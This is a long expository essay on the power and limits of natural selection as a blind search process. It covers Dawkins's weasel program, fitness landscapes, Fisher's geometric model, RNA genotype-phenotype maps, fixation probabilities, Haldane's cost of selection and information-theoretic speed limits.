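# What evolution and other blind optimisation processes can and cannot produce

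## What blind search is and what has been claimed for it

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. Charles Darwin published the idea in 1859 to explain why living things look designed. Until then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, the best explanation for the diversity, complexity and adaptation of life was a designer. Selection accounts for the same facts without one. The process has no foresight and contains no description of what an eye or a wing is for. It is still a kind of search, because variants arise and some are kept, but people who agree on all the biology disagree about how good a search it is.

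### Variation, inheritance and selection

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves, copies that mostly resemble the original, and occasional differences that affect how much further copying happens. The search is blind because new variants arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection acts on them only afterwards. A drought, for example, can help drought-resistant mutations spread, but it does not make them more likely to occur.

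Blind search can work without living cells. Around 1970, the origin-of-life chemist Leslie Orgel and the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman ran it in a test tube, in an experiment described in *Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013). An enzyme copied the RNA of a virus called Qβ in the presence of ethidium bromide, a molecule that wedges itself into RNA. The starting RNA could not replicate at an ethidium bromide concentration of 60 micromolar. The evolved RNA replicated readily at 100 micromolar and had come to need ethidium to replicate at its best. Copying errors produced variants, later copies inherited the errors, and the RNA that replicated fastest in that tube came to outnumber the rest, so the resistant sequence arose without anyone writing it.

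An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that the sequence gives rise to. Mutation alters the genotype, but survival depends on the phenotype. A type's fitness is its expected number of offspring relative to other types. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Even a useful variant may vanish early because the few individuals that carry it happen to die young. This is an example of genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is. Drift is stronger in small populations.

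A design space is the set of all designs that one could in principle write in a given code. For a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long, with four possible letters at each place, it contains about 10^602 sequences. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype and treats two genotypes as neighbours when a single mutation separates them. A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, though fitter genotypes may exist further away. The image goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured selection driving a population uphill to the nearest peak, where it might stay even with a higher peak across the valley. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that Wright's peaks were maxima of a whole population's average fitness, a distinction that matters later.

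Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also moves through a landscape in small steps. At each step, the training program computes which small changes to the network's parameters would reduce its error, and makes them. A blind search cannot compute this, so it finds out which changes help by trying them.

### The weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration that blind search differs from random guessing. He imagined a monkey at a typewriter with 27 keys, the capital letters and a space bar, trying to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer testing ten million strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^25.

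Dawkins then changed the procedure so that the program started with a random string, made many copies of it with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, and bred the next generation from that one. In the run he printed, the string had 3 characters right in the first generation, 11 in the tenth, 20 in the twentieth, 24 in the thirtieth and 27 in the fortieth. It matched the target completely at generation 43. If each generation contained a thousand copies (my guess, to give a sense of scale), the program would have examined 43,000 of the 10^40 possible strings.

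Progress slowed as the string improved, because helpful changes become rarer as a design gets better. When 25 characters are wrong, about one in 29 random single-letter changes is an improvement, but when only one character is wrong, the proportion falls to one in 728.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, worked out the mathematics for a close relative of the weasel. A player guesses every letter of an unknown word of L letters, drawn from an alphabet of K, learns which guesses are right, keeps those, and guesses again at the others. Each round on average removes a fraction 1/K of the letters still wrong, so the errors shrink geometrically and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the word's length. To a very good approximation the average is

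$$\frac{\ln L + 0.577}{\ln\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For the weasel line, with L = 28 and K = 27, this gives about 104 rounds. A player who started the whole word afresh after each failure would need K^L rounds on average, the familiar 10^40. (Dawkins's program does not lock correct letters in place as this model does. It can lose one to a copying error, but selection among many copies usually prevents that.)

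Wilf and Ewens also tried numbers meant to resemble biology. They assumed 20,000 genes, each due to be replaced by a better version, and a population with a million births a year. Each gene then gets roughly 250 new mutations a year, and if one in 10,000 is an improvement, it has about a 1 in 40 chance of finding one in any year. So L is 20,000 and K is 40, and the leading term of the formula comes to about 390 rounds. This refutes the argument that evolution must have needed an exponential number of trials. It is a much less reliable estimate of how long real evolution takes, because the model treats each gene's improvement as independent of the others and keeps it as soon as it appears. Wilf and Ewens point out that chance eliminates many favourable mutations before they spread.

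The weasel program is a flawed model of evolution in two ways. The first, which Dawkins himself stressed, is that it compares each string with a distant target, whereas evolution has no target and selects only for present survival and reproduction. The second flaw bears more directly on what a blind search can reach. The program rewards partial matches, so a string with nine correct letters beats one with eight, even though both are gibberish. Its fitness landscape has a single peak, and any string below that peak can be improved by changing one letter. This isn't guaranteed for real genes. Half of a working enzyme may do nothing, in which case a mutation that would be essential later brings no advantage when it first appears. The example shows that cumulative selection is enormously faster than guessing if a series of small improvements exists, but how often one exists is an empirical question.

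### Stupid but working, or cleverer than you are

Dawkins emphasises how much this process can build. Although mutation may be random, selection is not, and small gains can accumulate over many generations into organs that no single lucky accident would produce. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He treated natural selection as an algorithm, a mindless routine whose results follow whenever its conditions hold, and took the dangerous idea to be that design might not need a designer.

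The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this but objects to the admiration that often comes with it. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he argued that selection is simple enough for its inefficiency to be calculated. A beneficial gene spreads only when its carriers outbreed everyone else, which takes hundreds or thousands of generations. A second gene that is useful only alongside the first cannot spread until the first is common. Lineages also do not share adaptations, so a new venom in snakes does nothing for foxes, which is why he writes "evolutions" in the plural. Human engineers, by contrast, plan ahead and copy each other's work. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a short wiki entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, adds that evolution can reach only a very limited area of design space.

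Yudkowsky does think evolution is a marvel, because it works at all, regardless of how well. In his companion post *The Wonder of Evolution*, he asks who designed the agent if an intelligent agent designed nature. This old regress can end only in something that produces designs but was not itself designed. That first stage will do, however slow and wasteful it is, provided it works.

The slogan of the opposing view is Orgel's Second Rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are." (His First Rule is that whenever a spontaneous process is too slow or inefficient, a protein will evolve to improve it.) According to the Salk Institute (2007), where Orgel worked, his friend Francis Crick jokingly credited him with the second rule, and people now use it to answer arguments from ignorance, in which someone declares that a structure could not have evolved because they cannot imagine how. Dunitz and Joyce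 connect it with a saying among scientists who evolve molecules in the laboratory, "You get what you select for", which is a common explanation when an experiment goes awry. The Qβ molecules that came to depend on ethidium show how that can happen. The experiment selected for copying in the presence of ethidium, and a molecule that copies well only when ethidium is present meets that test.

Orgel's rule and Yudkowsky's thesis are largely compatible, because a process can be both hard to predict and slow. The rule is about how well a person can predict what selection will produce, while the thesis is about how much time and how many deaths each improvement takes. They do conflict when Dunitz and Joyce interpret the rule to mean that evolution is a better designer than any intelligent one. That seems too strong as a general claim. Yudkowsky grants that no engineer can build a self-replicating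 machine the size of a butterfly, but evolution has not produced a transistor or a rocket either.

One of the better replies to Yudkowsky's post was that a population runs millions or billions of experiments at the same time, so the time a single gene takes to spread is a poor measure of its total output. Willison (2007) reposted a version of this argument on his weblog, a warning that nobody should expect to out-design "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". The point about parallel trials is correct, and Wilf and Ewens's calculation depends on it. But running more trials in parallel only increases the number of candidates tested, and each candidate is no more likely to be an improvement.

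Another commenter quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They argue that because mutations are random, an engineer's finite intelligence does not limit the solutions evolution can find, and that only a superhuman engineer could have planned some of them. They are partly right, because engineers tend to ignore designs that look absurd, while random mutation does not rule them out. But this is a modest advantage in a space of 10^602 sequences, because it does not make the good ones easier to reach. A third commenter disputed the claim that lineages never share, citing hybrids between related species and viruses that carry genes from one species to another.

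People also object that calling evolution "dumb and slow" treats it as a program that a programmer could replace with gradient descent. Natural evolution is a physical process that happens wherever things copy themselves with differences, and which ones persist depends on the entire environment, so nobody has to define a score. This is true and explains why evolution needed nobody to set it up, but it doesn't show that evolution is any more efficient.

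### Whether selection optimises anything

One reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that evolution is an optimiser and proposed calling it a "diversifier" instead. Biologists have argued over a more careful version of that doubt for decades. Populations have not grown ever faster, though one might expect them to if selection keeps favouring fitter types. Kokko (2021) remarks in *The stagnation paradox* that nobody believes sharks and ginkgoes reproduced slowly in the Triassic.

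Her answer starts from what a fitness advantage measures. Put a million individuals of an ancestral type together with a million of an evolved type that is 70% fitter. All of the following outcomes fit that description:

| What happens | Ancestral type at the end | Evolved type at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 |
| The ancestral type holds steady | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 2,700,000 |
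| Resources cap the total | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 2,000,000 |

In every row the evolved type's share rises from 50% to 63%, but in the last row the population does not grow. The evolved type's advantage there is only over the ancestral type. Once the ancestral type has died out, each member of the evolved type replaces itself on average, as members of the ancestral type did before the evolved type appeared.

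Kokko makes this precise with a decomposition taken from earlier work by Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin. Write W for the mean fitness of the old population and W′ for that of the new one, with a subscript for the environment, E when the old type fills it and E′ when the new type does:

$$W'_{E'} - W_{E} = (W'_{E} - W_{E}) + (W'_{E'} - W'_{E})$$

Selection makes the first bracket positive, since the new type does better in the old surroundings. The second bracket is usually negative, because rivals are part of the surroundings and the rivals have improved. The geneticist Ronald Fisher called this the deterioration of the environment. The two can cancel, and the total can even fall. Trees, for example, compete for light by growing taller. When they all do this, the forest receives no more sunlight than before, and the trees have put resources into trunks that could have gone into seeds.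 Something similar has happened in a long-running laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. After 20,000 generations, the evolved bacteria generally outnumbered their ancestors when the two shared a flask. When grown on their own, however, they yielded fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestors did.

So absolute success need not rise, and neither need mean fitness in the population geneticist's sense. Birch distinguishes the claim that populations come to rest only where mean fitness is at a maximum from the claim that selection always pushes them towards higher mean fitness. Both hold in models of a single gene, given random mating, selection that acts only through survival, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each variant is. Both can fail with two genes. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model in which mean fitness falls although selection is the only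 force at work. This can happen because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, and a gene that helped a parent can harm a child who inherits it in a new combination. If fitness depends on how common a type is, a population can even settle stably at a fitness minimum.

A more defensible version applies to individuals. At many of the points where a population stops evolving, each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, as every tall tree is in a tall forest. This version also has exceptions, such as the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects people against malaria, and the population settles at a mixture in which some children inherit two copies and fall ill. The biologist Peter Hammerstein has argued that such mixtures are temporary stops, like those of a streetcar, on the way to a more stable state that depends less on genetic detail. Birch concludes that universal principles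 of maximisation may be the wrong thing to look for, and that biologists would do better to find conditional ones and show that the conditions held for particular traits.

Leaving drift aside, selection makes a variant more common when its carriers currently leave more offspring than non-carriers. This gives the search a direction at each step and often leads to superb results, which justifies calling it an optimisation process. But the outcome need not be optimal, and no quantity need have risen throughout. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha makes a related distinction. A biologist can usefully treat a cactus as though it had the goal of surviving and grew spines for that purpose, because its traits evolved to serve a common end, but treating selection itself as an agent with a goal often leads to confusion. Okasha finds no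 theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and concludes that the claim that organisms are well adapted must rest on evidence about the organisms.

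## Which designs blind variation can reach

Selection can only keep or discard variants that have already arisen, and every variant is an altered copy of something already alive. A design can therefore be physically possible and better than anything in the population, yet never appear.

A single-letter copying error in a gene of 1,000 DNA letters can produce any of 3,000 sequences, because each letter can change to any of three others. At any one time, those 3,000 are nearly all that selection can act on, out of 10^602 possible sequences of that length. Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, explains why sequences two mutations away hardly matter. If the first mutation is harmful, its carriers stay rare, and the second mutation has to occur in one of them. The wait for the double mutant to spread is then on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the chance that a given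 letter mutates in one generation. With μ around 10^-9, that is 10^18 generations. The argument begins to break down in organisms with enormous populations or very high mutation rates. Some mutations duplicate, delete or rearrange long stretches of DNA, but they too start from DNA the organism already has.

Evolution also changes bodies by modifying existing parts. Losos (2017), in *Natural Selection*, borrows François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinkerer who builds things from whatever is lying around. Dolphins and penguins both descend from land animals, and both chase fast prey under water. Dolphins swim with their tails. Birds have tail feathers but no muscular tail for selection to strengthen, so penguins swim with their wings.

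### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 Ronald Fisher worked out how the chance that a random change helps an organism depends on the size of the change and the complexity of the organism. *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) reviews his model. In the model, an organism is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. Another point, the optimum, is the best combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. The organism starts at a distance z from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction, and the mutation helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

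Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. The new squared distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², which is smaller than z² whenever cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space of many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given line. The value of cos θ for a random direction therefore follows, approximately, a narrow bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. So the chance that the mutation helps is about

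$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take an organism with 100 traits. If r/2z is 0.05, which makes the mutation a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, then Φ's argument is 0.5 and the mutation has about a 31% chance of helping. If r/2z is 0.2, the argument is 2 and the chance falls to about 2%. With only two traits, where one can measure the angles directly, size matters much less:

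| Size of the mutation (r) | Chance it helps, 2 traits | Chance it helps, 100 traits |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the distance to the optimum | 48% | 31% |
| Four tenths of the distance | 44% | 2% |
| The whole distance | 33% | Less than one in a million |

Large changes to complex designs therefore almost always fail. A change's size is its effect on the organism, so a change to a single DNA letter can be large. Size is also relative to z, so a badly adapted organism can benefit from mutations that would ruin a well-adapted one.

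Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small steps, but he overlooked drift, which eliminates most tiny improvements. A new variant with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading. Tenaillon recounts that Orr later simulated populations adapting all the way to the optimum and found that the sizes of their steps were nearly exponentially distributed, with many small steps and a few large ones. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* compares this prediction with the measured effects of more than 3,000 stretches of DNA in plants and stickleback fish, and finds a close match.

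The model is least reliable on how much complexity hinders adaptation. Orr warns that it "cannot be taken literally", since it assumes that every mutation affects all traits equally. *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model* (2006) surveys measured mutations in species from bacteria to fruit flies and suggests that complexity may hinder adaptation, but much less than earlier theory implied. In experiments on mice, nematodes and yeast cited in *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate*, genes that influence more traits also tend to have larger effects on each, which may offset some of the disadvantage of complexity. The 2% above therefore describes an idealised organism, not the odds for a real animal. The broader result, that large random changes are unlikely to help when many things have to stay right, depends much less on the model's assumptions.

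### Many genotypes, few forms

Real mutations are more likely to point in some directions than others, whereas Fisher's model treats all directions as equally likely. The genetic code provides a simple example. Cells translate each group of three DNA letters into one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Each triplet has nine neighbours that differ from it by one letter. For TGG, which codes for tryptophan, two of those neighbours are stop signals and the other seven code for just five amino acids (arginine, glycine, leucine, serine and cysteine). Replacing tryptophan with phenylalanine, which is chemically more similar to it than most of those five, takes two mutations.

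The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that determines which phenotype each genotype produces. Biologists have studied it most closely in RNA, because a strand of RNA folds back on itself into a shape that a computer can predict from the sequence. Schaper and Louis (2014) used this map in *The Arrival of the Frequent* to test how the supply of variation affects evolution. The roughly 1.1 × 10^12 possible RNA sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes, an average of nearly 100 million sequences per shape. The sequences are distributed very unevenly among the shapes. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape at this length has about 10^10 times as many sequences as the rarest, and at 100 letters the estimated ratio is more than 10^50.

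When many sequences produce the same shape, single mutations often connect them into a neutral network. A population can drift through this network while keeping its working shape, and the set of new shapes one mutation away changes as it moves. Drift therefore extends the search well beyond the 3,000 neighbours of a single gene. For one common shape of 20-letter sequences, just over 75% of all the shapes such sequences can form are one mutation away from some part of the network.

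But the network touches some forms in very few places, so a form can be close by and still be very hard to reach. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, explains this with national borders. A step out of France may well land in Germany but will rarely land in Monaco, whereas any step out of Monaco by land ends in France.

Schaper and Louis derive how long a population has to wait. A varied population of N individuals, each with L letters that mutate at rate μ, produces about NLμ mutants per generation. If a fraction φ of mutations lead to a particular new form, the median time until it first appears is

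$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu \phi}$$

A form that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times longer to turn up. If the individuals in a population are nearly all identical, population size doesn't affect how long it takes to find forms that can be reached only after drifting, because they all test the same neighbours. This weakens the defence of evolution that appeals to large populations searching in parallel. In simulations with 20-letter RNA, the most common shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations, but more than 42% of the shapes bordering the neutral network had still not appeared after two billion.

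The delay can change which form takes over a population. In another simulation, Schaper and Louis started 1,000 individuals on one shape of 12-letter RNA, with two fitter shapes available. Mutations produced one of these about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter, because the common shape appeared earlier and kept appearing. The population was then on a local peak, since no single mutation leads from the common shape to the rare one. At higher mutation rates, the rare shape appeared fairly regularly in this small example, but the ratios in longer RNA are much larger than 45.

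The forms that random mutation produces often tend to be simple and symmetrical. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this by imagining monkeys that type random computer programs instead of plain text. A monkey has almost no chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits directly. But if the string is 01 repeated 500 times, the monkey could produce it by typing a 21-character program that prints it. A symmetrical body or molecule similarly repeats its parts, so fewer letters of the genome have to be right, and the rest can vary without changing the result.

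To test this, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. They gave the same maximum fitness to all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles, so selection favoured none of them over the others. Only 17 of those shapes, just over a millionth of the total, look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Protein complexes with six subunits are far more symmetrical than the full range of possible ones. RNA 30 letters long can fold into about three million shapes, of which a database of natural RNA contains 17,603. How often each of these appears when random sequences are folded predicts fairly well how common it is in the database, with a correlation of 0.71.

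The tile simulation shows that biased variation alone can produce a strong tendency towards symmetry. Selection may still have played a part in real proteins, where symmetry might also bring advantages such as stability. Most of the strong evidence concerns molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the idea to Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program grows from a few "genes", but these are far simpler than embryos.

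### Awkward anatomy and missing designs

The limits of blind search do not explain every anatomical fault or missing design. A design may also be missing because it would not help, because the right mutations have not happened yet, or because it would be impossible for any designer. W. W. Norton's *Constraints on What Natural Selection Can Achieve*, a textbook section, discusses why no elephant has legs like a spider's. An animal's weight grows with the cube of its length, but the strength of a leg grows only with the square, because it depends on the leg's cross-section. Thin legs of bone would snap under an elephant's weight.

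A giraffe's neck has seven vertebrae, each nearly a foot long, whereas a swan's has 25 and that of the extinct marine reptile *Elasmosaurus* had 72. More vertebrae would probably make the giraffe's neck more flexible, so a neck with more of them looks both possible and useful. Yet almost all mammals have exactly seven. Nobody knows why, but Losos mentions a suggested link between the number of neck vertebrae and childhood cancer. If this is right, mammals with extra neck vertebrae do arise, but the mutations responsible also cause other harm.

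The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the voice box, is a clearer case of historical constraint. It goes from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart, and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short path to the gills, behind an artery. As necks lengthened and the heart moved away from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down, and at each stage lengthening the nerve slightly was an easier change than rerouting it.

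A direct nerve to the larynx would work well. A small minority of people have one on the right side, and they usually speak normally. But it appears when the artery the nerve normally loops around has formed in the wrong place, and the misplaced artery can press on the gullet and make swallowing difficult. So mutation and accident can produce the better nerve, at least on one side, but apparently only along with the misplaced artery.

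The vertebrate retina is also a famous fault, though a less convincing one. The light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerve cells that carry their signals, so the nerve fibres must pass back through the retina to reach the brain, leaving a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot, so the alternative is possible. Vertebrate evolution probably can't reach it, because the layout follows from the way the embryo's brain folds outward to form the eye. But it's not obvious that vertebrates would gain much by switching. Their light-sensitive cells lie against a layer of tissue that nourishes and renews them, and in the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the nerve layers part to let the light through.

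No animal has wheels, but many bacteria swim by spinning a flagellum, a helical filament with a rotary motor at its base. A large living wheel would need blood vessels and nerves to cross a joint that keeps turning, and they would twist until they tore. The bacterial filament avoids this problem because it is only a strand of protein. An animal could in principle grow a wheel from dead material such as horn, but there would still be little flat ground to roll it on. Either the joint problem or the lack of flat ground would be enough to explain why animals have no wheels, so their absence is no evidence for one explanation over the other.

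Animals may lack metal skeletons because these would be worse than bone. Organisms routinely handle metals. Chitons, a group of marine molluscs, have teeth hardened with an iron oxide, and some bacteria deposit tiny particles of metallic gold. But a steel skeleton would be heavy, and it could not grow or mend itself as bone does.

Radio is much harder to dismiss as useless, because many animals would benefit from signalling over long distances. The obstacle seems to be the available parts. Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, and a radio wave of that frequency is 300 kilometres long, far too long for an animal-sized antenna to transmit efficiently. A transmitter is also of little use until other animals have receivers. Electric fish communicate with electric fields, but only over short distances in water. Of the missing designs here, radio is the best candidate for a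 useful design that blind variation could not reach. But the case rests on nobody having thought of a workable series of steps, and Orgel's Second Rule is a warning against arguments of that kind.

It can also be hard to tell whether a design is unreachable or just hasn't been found yet. Schaper and Louis estimate that their simulated population would need more than 10^13 generations to discover every RNA shape that is one mutation away from a sequence it could occupy. At one generation a year, that is about 700 times the age of the universe.

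### Parts close to physical limits

Blind search can produce parts that work almost as well as physics allows. The rod cells of the vertebrate retina, which provide vision in dim light, can respond to a single photon. That is the smallest amount of light there is, so no detector could respond to less. Some enzymes are also close to a physical limit. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, converts its target molecule almost every time the two meet, so its speed is limited mainly by how fast molecules drift through water.

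Most enzymes are far slower than this. That doesn't necessarily mean the search failed, since a faster enzyme brings no advantage when another step limits the overall rate.

The backwards retina that people cite as a blunder contains near-perfect rod cells. Mutations can adjust the proteins in a rod one at a time, and in Fisher's model small changes are the most likely to be beneficial. Turning the retina around would require changing many parts of the embryo together. The quality of a part is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the layout, and vice versa.

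### Whether the space is fixed

Calling evolution a search through a design space suggests that the whole space exists beforehand. Erwin thinks this is a mistake because it ignores how organisms create new possibilities. The idea of a pre-existing space works for RNA of a fixed length, because we can list every possible sequence in advance. It works less well for animals, which all have roughly 18,000 to 20,000 genes. They differ in complexity mainly because of how those genes regulate one another, and the resulting body also depends on physical forces and the environment. By contrast, the biologist Andreas Wagner describes possible gene circuits as existing in a timeless library that evolution explores.

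The disagreement is partly about what to count. The set of all possible DNA sequences of every length is fixed and contains the genome of every animal that could ever exist, but we can't infer from this which genomes a lineage can reach. For example, a longer or stiffer feather is a small change for a lineage that already has feathers, but a lineage without them would have to evolve feathers first.

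The usefulness of a design can change as well. Erwin notes that grasses arose and split into their major groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. For most of that time, teeth suited to eating grass would have been little use. They became useful because grasses spread, not because mutation could produce different teeth than before.

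## How fast selection can act

A useful mutation usually starts in a single individual, and simple formulas give its chance of spreading and the time this takes.

### The spread of one favourable mutation

Suppose carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers, so s = 0.03 means 3% more offspring. Biologists call s the selection coefficient. If a fraction p of the population carries the mutation, the odds of carrying it are p/(1 − p). Carriers contribute to the next generation in proportion to p(1 + s) and non-carriers in proportion to 1 − p, so the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, whatever the value of p.

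In a population of N, the odds start at about 1/N, when there is one carrier, and end at about N, when there is one non-carrier left. They have to grow by a factor of N² in total. Because ln(1 + s) is close to s when s is small, the number of generations this takes is about

$$T = \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

Yudkowsky uses this formula in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the mutation takes 768 generations to reach everyone. In a population five times as large, it takes only 107 generations more, because the time depends on the logarithm of N. The size of the advantage matters much more. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, his figure for humans in hunter-gatherer times, the mutation takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years at 25 years each. It is very rare or nearly universal for most of this time. In the 768-generation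 example, it takes only about 306 generations to go from 1% to 99%.

Most favourable mutations disappear long before that. In a population of constant size, a carrier leaves 1 + s surviving offspring on average, but the actual number varies by chance. Assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent chance events occur, and let P be the probability that a carrier's line survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

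$$1 - P = e^{-(1+s)P}$$

When a mutation's advantage s is small, its chance of spreading, which Fisher overlooked, is approximately P = 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading. The result does not depend on population size, because the main risk of losing the mutation comes in the first few generations, when it has only a handful of carriers however large the population is.

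A lost mutation can occur again. In a population of a million with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, a given letter mutates about once every hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of success, the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations. Spreading through the population then takes another 921 generations. An adaptation that needs several such mutations, one after another, takes correspondingly longer.

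### The drift barrier

A mutation with no effect on fitness can also reach fixation. A population of N people has 2N copies of each gene, and drift alone gives each copy a 1/(2N) chance of becoming the ancestor of all later copies. Selection has little influence on the outcome unless s is larger than about 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. Biologists call this threshold the drift barrier.

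For humans, a common estimate of Nₑ over the long term is 10,000, which puts the barrier at an effect of about 0.005%. The standard formula for fixation in a finite population then gives these chances, compared with those of a mutation that has no effect:

| Change in offspring from one copy | Chance of fixation if helpful | Chance of fixation if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.2 times neutral | 0.8 times neutral |
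| 0.01% | 4 times neutral | 0.07 times neutral |
| 0.1% | 40 times neutral | Practically zero |

In a species with a small effective population size, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 100,000 reaches fixation almost as often as a harmless one. In a species with an effective size of ten million, selection would reliably eliminate it. The geneticist Michael Lynch has argued that this limit on selection also explains why DNA copying errors are not rarer. Once a lineage copies its DNA accurately enough, further improvements help too little for selection to preserve them.

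### Competition between mutations

If favourable mutations don't interfere with one another, a population accumulates them at a rate of NUP, where N is the population size, U is the number of new favourable mutations per genome per generation, and P is the chance that each one spreads. A population twice as large should then adapt twice as fast. But *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* explains that P falls as the rate rises, because each mutation that spreads reduces the chances of the others.

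The effect is strongest in organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, as bacteria mostly do. Suppose one cell acquires mutation A, which gives it a 3% advantage, and another acquires mutation B, which gives it a 2% advantage. The descendants of the first cell eventually displace those of the second, and B disappears with them. B can then spread only if it occurs again in a cell that already has A.

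The formulas above show when this starts to matter. While one mutation spreads, the number of others that arise and would have succeeded on their own is about NU × 2s × 2 ln(N)/s, or 4NU ln N, since the selection coefficient cancels out. In a population of 100,000, this number exceeds one when favourable mutations arise more often than once every 46 generations. Beyond that point, most of the extra mutations that a larger asexual population produces are lost.

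Sexual reproduction reduces the waste through recombination, which puts the parents' genes into new combinations. A parent with A and a parent with B can have a child with both, who has an advantage of about 5%. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a favourable mutation can still displace others near it.

### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. Suppose that in each generation selection kills a fraction s of the individuals without the new version. When a fraction p of the population has it, these deaths amount to s(1 − p) of the population. Over the whole replacement they add up to

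$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{p_0}\right)$$

times the population size, where p₀ is the fraction that had the new version at the start. A weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes longer to spread, so s makes no difference to the total. A version that starts in one individual out of 100,000 costs 11.5 times the population size in deaths.

Selection must remove more individuals to replace one version of a gene with another when individuals have two copies of each gene, especially if the benefit appears only in those with two copies of the new version. The figure usually quoted from Haldane is one replacement per 300 generations. This corresponds to removing 30 times the population size in total, at a rate of a tenth of the population each generation.

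The calculation of how many deaths it takes to replace a gene is sound, but the speed limit depends on how many such deaths a species can sustain. Many deaths would happen anyway. If a pond has food for only 100 of its 1,000 tadpoles, 900 will die whether or not they differ genetically, and selection only affects which ones survive. Selective deaths could then make up far more than a tenth of each generation without endangering the species. One death can also count towards several replacements, because a tadpole that dies with ten inferior genes removes all ten. A variant that was already present in 10% of the population when it became useful also requires fewer deaths, totalling only 2.3 times the population size.

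Haldane's figure is therefore not a general speed limit, although it was very influential. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura compared proteins across species and concluded that genes had changed much faster than Haldane's figure would allow. He inferred that most of the changes were neutral and had spread by drift.

### Bits per generation

A count of replacements gives a trivial change the same weight as a very improbable one. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) counted bits instead, defining the genetic information in a result as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

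Drift alone would fix a variant that starts at frequency p₀ with probability p₀, so selection that fixes it adds log₂(1/p₀) bits of information. Haldane's cost for the same replacement is ln(1/p₀). The two differ only by a constant factor, which is why Kimura found that the rate of information gain is directly proportional to the cost. He took the cost to be 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that animals had accumulated around 10^8 bits since the Cambrian began, which he put at 500 million years ago.

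Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. His measure is the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while another species has only blue eyes, the second has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights in a species also adds one bit. If each pair of parents has c offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is approximately

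$$\log_2\left(\frac{c}{2}\right) \text{ bits per generation}$$

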